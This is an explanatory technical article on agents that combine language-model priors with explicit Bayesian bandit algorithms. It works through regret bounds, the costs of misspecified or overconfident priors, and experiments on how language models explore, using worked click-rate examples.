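# Language models that supply priors to explicit Bayesian decision algorithms

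## What does the language model do, and what does the algorithm do?

A hybrid agent is a decision-making program that combines a language model with an explicit algorithm. The language model, a neural network trained to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, supplies prior knowledge about the task. The algorithm, which usually fits on a page, updates the agent's beliefs as results come in and chooses each action. An online shop might use such an agent to decide which of twenty new advertisements to show. The language model would estimate from each advertisement's wording how often people will click on it. The algorithm would then choose which advertisements to show and update the estimates using actual clicks.

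The algorithms are much older than the language models. Thompson sampling, one of the most common, dates from 1933. Work that combines the two has grown quickly. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) covers over 100 papers, selected from more than 300 that were screened. These include papers that use the algorithm to tune the language model as well as papers that use the language model to help the algorithm.

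A statistical algorithm on its own starts with no knowledge and has to learn by making choices that may be bad. A language model starts with a good deal of general knowledge but may not weigh new evidence properly. When the two are combined, the explicit algorithm can ensure that the update is correct, but not that the prior or the reward model behind it is correct.

### Bandits and regret

The standard test problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. An agent faces K actions, or arms. Each arm a gives a random reward whose mean μ(a) is fixed but unknown to the agent. In each of T rounds, the agent picks one arm and sees its reward, but not the rewards the other arms would have given. It therefore has to try arms that may be poor (exploration) to find out which one to choose in the remaining rounds (exploitation). In a contextual bandit, the agent also sees side information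 (the context) before each choice, such as a description of the user who has just opened the page, and the expected reward depends on both the context and the arm.

Regret measures what the learning cost. Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, define it in the usual way:

R(T) = T·μ⋆ − E[ μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T) ]

Here μ⋆ is the mean reward of the best arm and a_t is the arm chosen in round t. If the best arm has a mean reward of 0.6 and the others 0.4, each wrong choice adds 0.2 to the regret, so an agent that chooses wrongly in all of 500 rounds has a regret of 100. Some regret is unavoidable, but with a good algorithm it grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, for instance in proportion to √T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

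That formula concerns one fixed problem. A bound on worst-case regret, often called frequentist regret, must hold for every fixed problem in some class, whatever the agent's prior. Bayesian regret is the mean regret over problems drawn at random from the agent's own prior. The two can differ greatly. Suppose the prior gives 99% probability to advertisement A being better than advertisement B. An agent that always shows A has low Bayesian regret over any moderate number of rounds, because the prior gives the contrary case only 1% probability. If B is in fact better, the agent's regret grows with every round. This case is the main concern when the prior comes from a language model.

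### One update by hand

A Bayesian agent holds a probability distribution over hypotheses θ, each of which fixes what every arm pays. The distribution before any data is the prior, P₀(θ). The likelihood, L(D | θ), is the probability that hypothesis θ gives to the observed data D. Bayes' rule multiplies the two to get the posterior, the distribution after the data:

P(θ | D) ∝ P₀(θ) · L(D | θ)

The Beta distribution, written Beta(α, β), spreads probability over rates between 0 and 1 and has mean α/(α + β). For click rates, α can be read as a count of clicks and β as a count of showings without a click. If a language model reads an advertisement and estimates its click rate at 80%, a figure far above real rates but chosen for easy arithmetic, the designer can encode this guess as Beta(8, 2), as if the advertisement had already been shown ten times and clicked eight times. The shop then shows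 it ten times and gets three clicks. The algorithm adds 3 to α and 7 to β, which gives a posterior of Beta(11, 9), with mean 11/20 = 0.55.

The mean is halfway between the guess of 0.8 and the observed 0.3 because the guess has the weight of ten showings and there were ten actual showings. The designer chose that weight, and other choices would have led to different but equally correct updates. If the designer had written the same 80% guess as Beta(80, 20), the same clicks would have given Beta(83, 27), with a mean of 0.75. A flat prior, Beta(1, 1), would have given Beta(4, 8), with a mean of 0.33.

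Bayes' rule also doesn't flag a prior that conflicts with the data. If the true click rate were 0.8, ten showings would produce three or fewer clicks less than once in a thousand tries. Such a result casts serious doubt on the guess of 0.8, but the rule still averages that guess with the data. If the true rate is 0.3, an agent that starts from Beta(8, 2) needs about 90 showings before its mean falls to 0.35.

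### From belief to choice

Thompson sampling draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior and chooses the action that is best under it. In the shop, the algorithm draws one click rate for each advertisement from its Beta distribution and shows the advertisement with the highest draw. Suppose a second advertisement starts at Beta(1, 1) because the language model gave no estimate for it. At first, its draw is higher than the favourite's draw from Beta(8, 2) with probability 0.2. After the favourite's ten disappointing showings, that probability is 0.45. The agent explores more as its confidence in the favourite falls, without anyone having to tune the amount of exploration.

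UCB, short for upper confidence bound, uses no random draw. It chooses the arm with the highest sum of estimated reward and an uncertainty bonus. In UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002, the sum is

r̄(a) + √( 2 ln t / n(a) )

where r̄(a) is the average reward of arm a so far, n(a) is the number of times the agent has chosen it, and t is the current round. An arm with few tries has a large bonus and soon gets another one.

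LinUCB extends the idea to contextual bandits. It assumes that the expected reward is a linear function xᵀθ of a known feature vector x, which describes the context and the arm. The algorithm stores a matrix A, which begins as the identity matrix, and a vector b, which begins at zero. In each round it computes the estimate θ̂ = A⁻¹b and picks the arm with the largest value of

xᵀθ̂ + c·√( xᵀA⁻¹x )

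where c sets the size of the bonus. When the reward r arrives, the update for the chosen arm's features x is

A ← A + x xᵀ  and  b ← b + r x

Some versions keep a separate A and b for each arm. Roughly, A records how much evidence there is in each direction of the feature space, and b records the reward collected there. If the only feature always equals 1, A is the number of showings and b is the sum of the rewards. The language model's estimate of 80%, weighted as ten showings, then becomes A = 10 and b = 8. After three clicks in ten actual showings, A = 20 and b = 11, so the estimate is again 0.55, and the bonus falls from 0.32c to 0.22c. Prior knowledge therefore enters LinUCB through the starting values of A and b. Starting with values fitted to earlier or synthetic data is called a warm start, and starting with no information about rewards is called a cold start.

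### What a language model can supply

The Beta(8, 2) above is a reward prior, the simplest of four things that a language model can contribute. The designer asks the language model for it before the first round and can switch the model off afterwards.

A language model can also supply features or reward predictions, in which case it is used in every round. It can turn text into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, which LinUCB or Thompson sampling uses as x. In a larger role, it predicts each arm's reward directly. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (Berdica, Acero and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm of this second kind, LLMP-UCB. It sends the language model the same question about an arm several times, at a setting that makes the answers vary, and computes their mean μ̂ and standard deviation σ̂. It then chooses the arm with the largest μ̂ + βσ̂, where the constant β sets the weight of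 the uncertainty. This is UCB's selection rule, but the uncertainty is the spread of a language model's answers. LLMP-UCB is therefore a borderline case of the hybrid design, since no theorem relates that spread to how little the agent has seen of an arm.

The language model can also supply hypotheses about how the world works. A hypothesis may be a sentence, such as "this user only clicks on sport", or a world model, which describes (often as a program) how actions change the state of the world and produce rewards. The algorithm scores each hypothesis by its likelihood and shifts probability towards those that predicted the data well. Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) is Thompson sampling over whole world models, and Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) built a PSRL agent from three language models.

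The language model's remaining contribution is to propose candidate actions, which matters when there are too many arms to try them all. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, had language models pick a shortlist from 1,682 films and then ran UCB1 on the shortlist for 1,000 rounds. Shortlists of ten films scored about 735 when Mistral-7B picked them, about 672 when Qwen-2.5 did, and 570 when they were picked at random. However, UCB1 can only find the best film on the shortlist, so it can't make up for a language model that leaves out everything a user likes.

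In a full hybrid agent, the algorithm handles the likelihood, the update and the exploration rule. Chen and colleagues split a bandit system into six components: the objective, the definition of the arms, the assumptions about the environment, the form of the reward, the sampling strategy and the final decision rule. The language model contributes mostly to the arms, the environment and the reward. The sampling strategy and the decision rule stay explicit, and regret proofs deal mostly with these two components.

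### What a proof must assume without an explicit algorithm

There are regret guarantees for agents made only of language models, but they rest on a strong assumption. The clearest example is RAFA, which Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024) designed and analysed in *Reason for Future, Act for Now*. RAFA operates in a Markov decision process, an extension of the bandit in which an action also changes the state and so affects the rewards available later. At each step, RAFA prompts a language model with a memory buffer D of past states, actions and rewards, plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first action and stores the result. The language model's parameters never change, so all the learning has to happen through the prompt.

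One version of RAFA explores by posterior sampling. Its guarantee, Theorem 5.10, depends on Assumption 5.9, which posits a mechanism called LLM+PS. The mechanism turns the memory buffer D into transition probabilities P̃ and a reward function r̃. For every state s, action a, buffer D and value function V, the assumption requires the two quantities

r̃(s, a) + γ·(P̃V)(s, a)  and  r_θ⋆(s, a) + γ·(P_θ⋆V)(s, a)

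to be independent and identically distributed, conditional on D. Here θ⋆ is the parameter of the real environment, γ is the discount on future rewards, and PV is the expected value of the next state under the transition probabilities P. The left-hand quantity is what an action is worth in the world that the language model describes. The right-hand quantity is what it is worth in the real one. Since the agent does not know θ⋆, the distribution of θ⋆ given D is simply the posterior. In effect, then, the assumption is that every time RAFA prompts the language model for a description of the world, the answer is a fresh draw from the correct Bayesian posterior.

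Liu and colleagues add a regularity condition on the environment (Assumption 5.5) and a planner that is accurate to within ε. From these they derive a Bayesian regret of order

L·√(E[H₀ − H_T])·√T / (1 − γ) + ε·T / (1 − γ) + L·E[H₀ − H_T] / (1 − γ)

where L bounds the size of rewards plus values, and H₀ − H_T is the fall in the entropy of the posterior over T steps, a measure of how much the agent has learned. With a planning error ε that shrinks like 1/√T, regret grows like √T, apart from the slower growth of the entropy term. The average in this bound runs over environments drawn from the prior, so the theorem takes the prior to be right as well.

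The support for Assumption 5.9 is weak. Liu and colleagues suggest approximating LLM+PS with the bootstrap, by resampling the memory buffer with replacement and prompting the language model with the result. They cite statistical results showing that the bootstrap recovers the posterior as the data grow without limit, but an agent most needs to explore when it has hardly any data. They also show that language models predict better with more examples in the prompt. In one test, GPT-4 learned from six examples to find the best of 100 arms when the reward of one arm revealed the answer. But improving with data is a much weaker property than sampling from the posterior, and many crude estimators also improve with data. RAFA's success in practice does not establish the assumption either. A version that plans by tree search completed 99% of 134 simulated household tasks, but an agent can finish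 such tasks without ever producing a correct posterior draw.

An explicit updater computes the posterior instead of relying on an assumption about it. Given the Beta(8, 2) prior and three clicks in ten showings, the posterior is Beta(11, 9), and any statistics library can sample from it. We still have to assume that the prior and the likelihood fit the world, and the regret guarantee is restored only under conditions on the prior.

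### How language models explore on their own

This matters in practice because language models have so far explored poorly without help. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a choice of five buttons over 500 rounds. In more than 60% of the runs with a basic prompt, the model never pressed the best button again after some early point, which they call a suffix failure. The only combination of model and prompt that explored satisfactorily relied on outside code to summarise the history as an average for each arm, which is already a step towards a hybrid agent. Small models released later do no better. Over 500 rounds of a similar problem, Gurjar and colleagues measured a regret of 90 for Llama-3.1 8B at its most deterministic setting, against 17.6 for UCB and 25.7 for Thompson sampling; the model chose the best arm in a tenth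 of the rounds. In *TextBandit* (2025), a test that poses bandit problems in words, four small models picked the best arm between 25% and 89% of the time. Qwen3-4B did best, at 89%, far ahead of the larger Qwen3-8B, at 37.5%.

Reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, have closed part of the gap. Harris and Slivkins found that GPT-5-mini always identified the arm with the best record when given a finished history of a simple bandit. On contextual problems, every language model they tried still did worse than a plain linear regression. Reading a history is also easier than choosing what to try next. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, separated these two skills with a game in which players sample four buttons, without reward, to find the one that tends to show red. Extended reasoning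 cut the losses from drawing wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but the losses from choosing uninformative samples by only 3.0. Several models matched or beat people at drawing the conclusion, but all were worse than people at choosing what to sample. The game is not a reward bandit, so the results are little guide to the size of regret, but they show that the weakness is in exploration, which a hybrid agent assigns to the algorithm instead of the language model.

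Ordinary bandit tests cannot detect a further problem, which depends on what the arms are called. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) defines a semantic bandit as a bandit with a text label for each arm and a scenario, such as choosing which field to farm. The labels do not affect the rewards. In the main experiment, three arms paid 75, 50 and 25. Some conditions had no noise, so trying each arm once was enough to identify the best. The experiment compared meaningless labels, such as "f4tjo5", with labels that suggest a ranking, such as "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". The ranking labels either matched the arms' true ranking or had the top and bottom labels swapped. Regret was measured on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means choosing the worst arm every time.

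UCB1, which does not use the labels, scored 0.15 throughout. In the scenario that explicitly described a bandit problem, Qwen3-32B scored 0.16 with meaningless labels, 0.00 with helpful rank labels and 0.79 with swapped ones. OLMo-3.1 32B scored 1.00 in a clothing scenario with swapped rank labels. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was far steadier and mostly stayed close to UCB1, but in the clothing scenario, with labels that drew on general knowledge about clothes, its score rose from 0.07 to 0.56 when the labels were made misleading. Qwen3 and OLMo generally explored more when the arms' rewards were −25, −50 and −75 than when they were 75, 50 and 25, although the differences between the arms are identical, except where the models already tried every arm under positive rewards. In a separate test that varied only the first reward, the minus sign changed Gemini's behaviour only in the clothing scenario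 with general-knowledge labels. Warning the models in the prompt that labels may mislead usually lowered regret where the labels were bad and raised it where they were good.

Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times and warn against firm statistical conclusions. The change from 0.00 to 0.79 is too large to be due to chance, but the smaller effects may not replicate. None of the three models is among the strongest of 2026.

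Labels can still mislead a hybrid agent. If the worst arm is labeled "Highest", the language model may well give it a high expected reward, which the designer may well encode as a prior equivalent to Beta(8, 2). The label then has as much weight as ten showings of that arm. Each further showing reduces the label's influence at a rate the designer can calculate in advance, and Thompson sampling meanwhile keeps giving the other arms some chance of being chosen.

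## Does exact Bayesian updating bring back the regret guarantee?

Exact Bayesian updating does not bring back the regret guarantee by itself. The guarantee requires that the agent compute the posterior correctly, that the likelihood describe how the data really arise, and that the true problem be a draw from the prior. An explicit algorithm ensures only the first of these.

### What each condition requires

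RAFA's theorem has to assume that the posterior is computed correctly. When the prior is a Beta distribution and the data are clicks, computing it takes only simple addition. For richer hypotheses, such as whole programs, designers often have to approximate the posterior, so the assumption is safe only when the exact posterior is easy to compute.

The likelihood can be wrong in ways that changing the prior cannot fix. The Beta update treats every showing of an advertisement as an independent trial with the same click rate. Suppose the shop shows one advertisement ten times to the same visitor, who ignores it each time. The algorithm adds 10 to β, as if ten different people had ignored it, although the ten refusals provide little more evidence than one. The posterior is then much too narrow, even though the update was computed exactly.

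Each advertisement has just one true click rate, so the requirement that the truth be a draw from the prior is easier to understand over many tasks. Suppose a language model's guesses lead the designer to assign Beta(8, 2) to a thousand advertisements. Their true click rates should average 80%, and about twenty should be below 50%. If half are below 50%, the prior is wrong, even if each guess looked sensible.

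*Bayesian Online Model Selection* (2026) proves a Bayesian regret bound for an agent that chooses among several learning algorithms as it runs. Its assumptions, which it calls standard, include access to a correct prior. In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, Russo and Van Roy (2014) distinguish hard knowledge, the family of possible worlds the agent considers, from soft knowledge, how likely it thinks each of them is. They observe that nearly all earlier regret bounds depended only on hard knowledge. A language model provides soft knowledge when it supplies a prior, and also hard knowledge if it supplies the list of hypotheses.

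### Why a confident prior gives a small bound

Russo and Van Roy's own bound does depend on soft knowledge, which makes it the natural guarantee for a hybrid agent. Let q(a) be the prior probability that arm a is the best one. The entropy of q measures the agent's uncertainty about which arm that is:

H(q) = −Σ q(a) ln q(a)

It is zero when the agent is certain and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K arms are equally likely to be best. For rewards between 0 and 1, the Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling over T rounds is at most

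√( ½ · K · H(q) · T )

so it is of order √(H(q)KT).

The proof uses the information ratio Γ, which Russo and Van Roy define for round t as the square of the expected regret in that round, divided by the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty about the best arm. They show that Γ is never more than K/2 under Thompson sampling, so a round with high expected regret must also have a large expected reduction in uncertainty. The uncertainty starts at H(q) and can't fall below zero, so the expected reductions over all rounds add up to at most H(q). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then converts this limit on total information into the limit on total regret.

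For the shop with twenty advertisements and 10,000 rounds, a flat prior gives an entropy of about 3.0 and a regret bound of 547. If the language model gives one advertisement a 90% chance of being best and splits the rest evenly among the others, the bound falls to about 250. It falls to 92 at 99% and to zero at complete certainty.

None of these figures depends on whether the language model picked the right advertisement. The bound would still be 92 if the model had put its 99% on the worst one. The proof computes every expectation under the agent's own posterior, so "expected regret" here means the regret the agent expects. That matches the real average only if the world is drawn from the agent's prior. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) remarks that the definition of Bayesian regret essentially assumes a correct prior, and that a prior that puts all its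 probability on one hypothesis trivially has zero Bayesian regret.

The bound is also limited by its entropy term, which can grow with the number of arms. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Logistic Bandits* (2024) points out that this entropy becomes infinite when the actions form a continuum, such as all possible prices, and replaces it with the entropy of a rounded-off version of the unknown parameter. When rewards are linear in d known features, Russo and Van Roy can replace K by d, which helps a shop with thousands of products and a few dozen features. Both modified bounds still apply to regret averaged over problems drawn from the agent's prior.

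### What a wrong prior costs on a single problem

A bound on Bayesian regret also implies a bound for each fixed problem. Bayesian regret is the average of the regrets under the individual hypotheses, weighted by prior probability, and none of those regrets is negative. So if the true hypothesis has prior probability p, its regret is at most the Bayesian regret divided by p. With two arms, 10,000 rounds and a 99% prior probability that one particular arm is better, the entropy bound on Bayesian regret is about 24. If the other arm is actually better, the bound on regret is 24 divided by 0.01, or about 2,400.

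Liu and Li worked out the exact form of this dependence for the simplest interesting case, with two actions and two candidate models, one of them true. The worst-case regret of Thompson sampling is of order √(T/p) when the true model's prior probability p is small, and of order √((1−p)T) when p is close to 1. For each case they also constructed a problem on which Thompson sampling incurs regret of that order, so the bounds' dependence on T and p can't be improved. The upper bounds assume that no reward is much more likely under one model than under the other.

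With T = 10,000 and constants dropped, the regret bound is 1,000 when p = 0.01 and 10 when p = 0.99. The same algorithm with the same exact update can therefore do a hundred times worse when the language model is confidently wrong.

The problem constructed for a poor prior shows where the regret comes from. Arm 2 gives a reward with probability ½ under both models, so choosing it doesn't help the agent learn which model is true. Arm 1 gives a reward with probability ½ + Δ under the true model and ½ − Δ under the false one. The gap Δ shrinks as the horizon T grows, and for our numbers it is about 0.035. Thompson sampling chooses arm 1 only when it draws the true model, which at first happens in one round out of a hundred. At that rate, 10,000 rounds provide about a hundred informative trials, and with so small a gap these typically move the odds on the true model from 1:99 to about 1:36. The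 agent therefore chooses the wrong arm in most rounds and loses Δ in expected reward each time, for a total of up to T·Δ, or about 350.

For a good prior, Liu and Li reversed the roles, so that the uninformative arm is the best one and the agent loses Δ only in the roughly 1% of rounds when it draws the false model. If the posterior hardly moves, the total regret is about 3.5. The ratio of poor-prior to good-prior regret is again a hundred, although both totals are smaller than the round figures of 1,000 and 10. The lower bounds that Liu and Li proved have even smaller constants, and guarantee only that regret is at least about 4 in the poor-prior problem. The formulas are therefore reliable for how regret changes with T and p, but not for its size in a particular application.

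Their upper bounds rest on a lemma about the reciprocal of the posterior probability of the true model. The expected value of this reciprocal after the next observation equals its current value, which makes it a martingale. Suppose the true click rate is 0.6, the only rival hypothesis is 0.4, and each has probability ½, so the reciprocal is 2. A click raises the true hypothesis's probability to 0.6 and lowers the reciprocal to 1.67. The absence of a click lowers the probability to 0.4 and raises the reciprocal to 2.5. Since clicks occur with probability 0.6, the expected reciprocal is 0.6 × 1.67 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 2.

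This holds whichever arm the agent chooses, and it limits how badly luck can mislead an exact updater. By a standard inequality for martingales, the chance that the true model's probability ever falls to a tenth of its starting value is at most one in ten. Liu and Li used the lemma to calculate how likely the posterior is to reach a high threshold before a low one, and then bounded the regret before and after it does so. But the lemma does not guarantee that the agent learns. If the agent keeps choosing an arm that gives it no information, the reciprocal stays constant, which is consistent with the lemma. The lemma also requires the true model to be on the list and its likelihood to be correct.

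Non-Bayesian methods can be fragile in the same way. Liu and Li compared Thompson sampling with EXP4, a non-Bayesian algorithm that weights several advisers and adjusts the weights according to their record. EXP4's worst-case regret depends on its starting weights as much as Thompson sampling's depends on its prior, up to logarithmic factors. Any agent that benefits from a strong hint has higher regret when such a hint is wrong, at least when the candidate models have nothing in common.

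That last qualification matters for the Beta priors in the shop. Beta(8, 2) gives every exact click rate a probability of zero, so p would be zero whatever the true rate, and √(T/p) would be infinite. The prior does not do that much harm, because a click rate of 0.61 leads to almost the same data and choices as one of 0.60, so the relevant quantity is the probability the prior puts near the truth. Liu and Li do not assume that models are similar in this way, which they note is why their lower bounds do not contradict the good results known for flat priors over many models.

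### Short tasks and small errors

Liu and Li's p is a probability given to a single true model. A shop that runs many campaigns might care more about how far its prior is from the real distribution of click rates. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, measured this with the total variation distance, TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two priors give to any one event. They compared Thompson sampling under the wrong prior with Thompson sampling under the right one, on problems drawn from the right one. The difference in total expected reward is at most

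2 · T² · TV · B

where T is the horizon, the number of rounds in a task, and B is the largest possible difference between the mean rewards of two arms.

The square comes from two effects, each of which contributes a factor of T. In each round, the chance that the two versions of the agent choose differently is on average at most 2·TV, so the chance that they do so at least once over T rounds is at most 2·T·TV. After they first choose differently, the argument doesn't guarantee that they will agree again, so they may differ by B in every round, or T·B in all.

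With TV = 0.01 and B = 1, the bound is 2 at a horizon of 10. This guarantee is meaningful but weak, since the total reward available is at most 10. At a horizon of 50 the bound is 50, the most any agent could lose in 50 rounds, so it is uninformative at longer horizons. Simchowitz and colleagues showed that the quadratic dependence on the horizon is unavoidable in general, because with many more arms than rounds, some pairs of priors produce a loss of about T²·TV/2.

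A total variation (TV) distance of 0.01 is also a very small error. Suppose the click rates of one kind of advertisement really follow Beta(7, 3), with mean 0.7, and the language model's guess leads to Beta(8, 2), with mean 0.8. Most people would call that a good guess, but the TV distance between the two is 0.31, and with B = 1 the bound is already uninformative in the second round. If the real distribution is Beta(3, 7) and the guess is the same, the distance is 0.91.

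The result still covers any algorithm whose choices shift only slightly when its posterior shifts slightly, although the bound grows with the number of posterior samples the algorithm uses for each decision. It also extends to contextual bandits and to planning problems in which the agent can't see the full state of the world. But it excludes agents with abrupt rules. For example, an agent that always picks a certain arm if the prior gives that arm any chance of being best may behave quite differently after a tiny change to the prior.

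Simchowitz and colleagues also found in simulations that a prior needs to capture the correlations between arms as well as each arm's average reward. Each task had ten rounds and six arms, split into two groups with strongly correlated rewards within each group. Learners estimated the prior from earlier tasks. A learner that estimated only the mean of each arm soon beat a fixed wrong prior, but it eventually levelled off at much worse performance than one that also estimated the correlations. A designer who asks a language model about one arm at a time gets no estimate of these correlations.

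The quality of the prior matters more in a task of ten rounds than in a very long one. Over a very long run, a Bayesian agent needs only what Simchowitz and colleagues call a "grain of truth", meaning some positive prior probability on the true environment, however small, because enough data will eventually correct a poor prior. But their example is a short task, in which a news site recommends a handful of articles to a new reader before the reader leaves. Prior knowledge from a language model is most valuable in short tasks like this because the agent has no time to learn from scratch, but the agent also has no time to recover if that prior is bad.

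### From prediction error to regret

A loss that grows with the square of the horizon becomes very large in long tasks. Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable result in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* by measuring the error differently. Their agent uses a sequence model that predicts an arm's next outcome from a text description and the outcomes so far. Before each choice, the agent simulates every reward it has not yet seen, one at a time, adding each simulated reward to the input for the next. It then picks the arm with the highest average across observed and simulated rewards, and discards the simulated ones. If the sequence model is correct, this is Thompson sampling with simulated future rewards in place of a sampled click rate.

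Generating whole futures matters because a prediction of the next outcome does not determine a prior. Cai and colleagues compare a fair coin with a coin that has the same unknown face on both sides. Both have a 50% chance of heads on the first toss. After that toss, every later result of the second coin is known, while the fair coin's chance of heads is still 50%. In their experiments, agents that drew only one simulated reward per arm explored badly, and their regret could grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A language model's estimate of 50% is also incomplete until somebody decides how much weight to give it against new data.

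In one version of the system, a neural network reads a headline and outputs the α and β of a Beta distribution. The prediction is (α + clicks)/(α + β + showings), the same update as in the shop example. This version is fully a hybrid agent. In the more flexible version, the sequence model does the updating itself.

For K arms and T rounds, Cai and colleagues bound the average regret per round by

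√( K ln K / (2T) ) + √( (K/2) · excess loss )

The square root on the left is the usual regret from exploration and disappears as T grows. The excess loss is how much worse the sequence model predicts an arm's whole series of outcomes than the true process would, measured by the log probability of the observed outcomes. The proof places the agent in a world simulated by its own sequence model. The prior is correct there by construction, so Russo and Van Roy's argument applies, and the penalty accounts for the difference between the simulation and reality. The theorem assumes that the arms are independent and that the order of each arm's outcomes doesn't matter.

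If the likelihood is right and only the prior is wrong, the excess loss is at most the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) between the true prior and the agent's. KL is the average, under the true prior, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true prior to the agent's. Unlike in Simchowitz and colleagues' bound, the penalty per round does not grow with the horizon.

The two results are compatible because KL penalizes an unjustified exclusion much more heavily than total variation does. Suppose arm B is best in 1% of real tasks and the agent's prior rules this out completely. The total variation distance may be only 0.01, but the KL is infinite. A prior that excludes the truth is therefore not a small error when measured by KL. Neither bound is always better. At a horizon of 10, the total variation bound still limits the loss from this exclusion to 2, while the KL bound is uninformative.

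The KL bound is also loose for ordinary mistakes. The divergence between Beta(7, 3) and Beta(8, 2) is 0.30. If every arm has that divergence, the penalty with two arms is 0.55 per round, when the most an agent can lose is 1. With twenty arms the penalty is 1.7, which is more than the agent can lose, so the bound guarantees nothing. Reducing the penalty to 0.05 per round with twenty arms would require a KL of 0.00025 for each arm. The theorem does give designers a target for training, because they can measure a model's prediction loss on old data before they deploy it. They usually can't measure how much that loss exceeds the loss of predictions made from the true process, because they don't know the latter.

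Cai and colleagues trained the sequence model on 2,500 arms, then tested the method on ten-arm problems from the same source, repeating the experiment 500 times. The method's regret came close to that of Thompson sampling with the true prior and likelihood. Versions limited to a single Beta distribution per arm did less well because the true prior had two peaks. These results are good evidence that a prior learned from relevant data can be accurate enough, but weaker evidence that a language model's stated guess can be, since nothing ensures that the guess matches the click rates in a particular shop.

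The theory also explains why an accurate prior is so valuable when there are many arms. Under a correct model, Thompson sampling plays any arm whose prior probability of being best is below 1/T less than once on average. With 1,000 arms and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is 0.59 per round if no arms are ruled out, and 0.18 if the text descriptions leave only twenty plausible arms. An incorrect model rules out arms just as firmly, and then the agent never collects the data that would reveal the error.

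### When the truth is not on the list

The extreme case can occur with only two arms. Arm A is known to have a mean reward of 0.5. Arm B's true mean is 0.6, but the language model proposes only two hypotheses for it, 0.2 and 0.45. Thompson sampling always chooses A, because A is the better arm under either hypothesis. The rewards from A are equally likely under both hypotheses, so the posterior stays equal to the prior. The agent's expected regret therefore grows by 0.1 every round indefinitely, reaching 1,000 after 10,000 rounds.

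Every step of the updating is correct. The entropy bound is zero here because A is best under every hypothesis, so the agent has no uncertainty about which arm to choose. Liu and Li's lemma does not apply because it tracks the probability of the true model, which is not on the list.

Lack of exploration is only part of the problem. Suppose the shop gives the agent an old record in which arm B had 600 successes in 1,000 trials. The posterior moves almost entirely to 0.45, the closer of the two hypotheses. That is still below 0.5, so the agent keeps choosing A despite the evidence. UCB1 has no list of hypotheses, so it would try both arms and work from their averages. If the language model had added 0.6 to the list with a probability of 1%, Thompson sampling would have tried B about once in a hundred rounds, and those trials would tend to raise that probability.

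When the hypotheses disagree about which arm is best, the agent does experiment, but that may not be enough to restore the regret guarantee. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, classified the long-run behavior of Thompson sampling with two arms, normally distributed reward noise, and two models, neither of which has to be true. The behavior depends on which model better predicts the data from each arm.

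Suppose two arms actually pay 0.5 and 0.6. The first hypothesis is that they pay 0.5 and 0.2, which would make arm 1 best, and the second is that they pay 0.3 and 0.6, which would make arm 2 best. Each hypothesis has the correct payoff for its own best arm, so pulling either arm produces evidence for the hypothesis that favors it. Dai and colleagues call this the self-confirming regime. The posterior settles on one of the hypotheses, and which one depends on luck in the early rounds. If it settles on the first, the agent loses 0.1 per round from then on.

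If the hypotheses are instead (0.9, 0.6) and (0.5, 1.0), each one exaggerates the arm it recommends. A language model asked to argue for different options might plausibly make this mistake. Choosing arm 1 produces disappointing results and shifts belief towards arm 2, and choosing arm 2 then shifts belief back, so the posterior never settles. The two shifts are equally strong here, so in the long run the agent uses each arm half of the time and loses an average of 0.05 per round. The correct description, (0.5, 0.6), combines the accurate half of each hypothesis, but Bayes' rule only reweights the hypotheses it has and can't combine them into a new one.

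If one hypothesis predicts both arms better than its rival, the posterior converges to it from any starting point that gives both some probability. Dai and colleagues conclude that whether regret grows more slowly than T depends on whether the posterior settles on a model that recommends the right action, even if that model is wrong about much else. A language model's hypotheses can therefore be useful without being true, but there is no general reason to expect the most accurate of several false hypotheses to rank the actions correctly. With larger sets of models, Dai and colleagues expect the posterior to settle on one or a few of them more often than it wanders among all of them.

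A linear reward model, such as LinUCB's, can have the same problem as a short list of hypotheses, because it excludes the truth whenever real rewards are not linear in the features.

### Full support, and how long it takes

A Beta prior has full support, meaning that it never excludes any click rate strictly between 0 and 1, so it always contains the grain of truth. A form of worst-case guarantee therefore still holds. Russo and Van Roy report a result by Agrawal and Goyal that Thompson sampling with flat priors and yes-or-no rewards has a worst-case regret of order √(KT ln T). Cai and colleagues describe the classical results more broadly, as showing that regret grows more slowly than T under a fixed prior with full support.

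How long the agent takes to find the better arm depends on the weight of the prior. Suppose arm A has a known success rate of 0.5 and arm B has a true rate of 0.6, but the language model guesses 0.2 for B. If the designer encodes the guess as Beta(2, 8), which has the weight of ten trials, Thompson sampling draws a value above 0.5 for B with probability 0.02. It therefore first tries B after about 50 rounds on average, with a regret of about 5 by then. The probability of choosing B then rises to 0.055 if the trial succeeds and falls to 0.011 if it fails. Early learning is slow and depends partly on luck, but the agent does get evidence about B.

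If the designer encodes the same guess as Beta(20, 80), the probability of choosing B in a given round is about 2 in 10 billion. The agent will almost certainly not try B in 10,000 rounds, so it loses 1,000, the same as when 0.6 was missing from the list. The prior still has full support and the asymptotic theorem holds, but the average wait for the first trial of B is more than four billion rounds.

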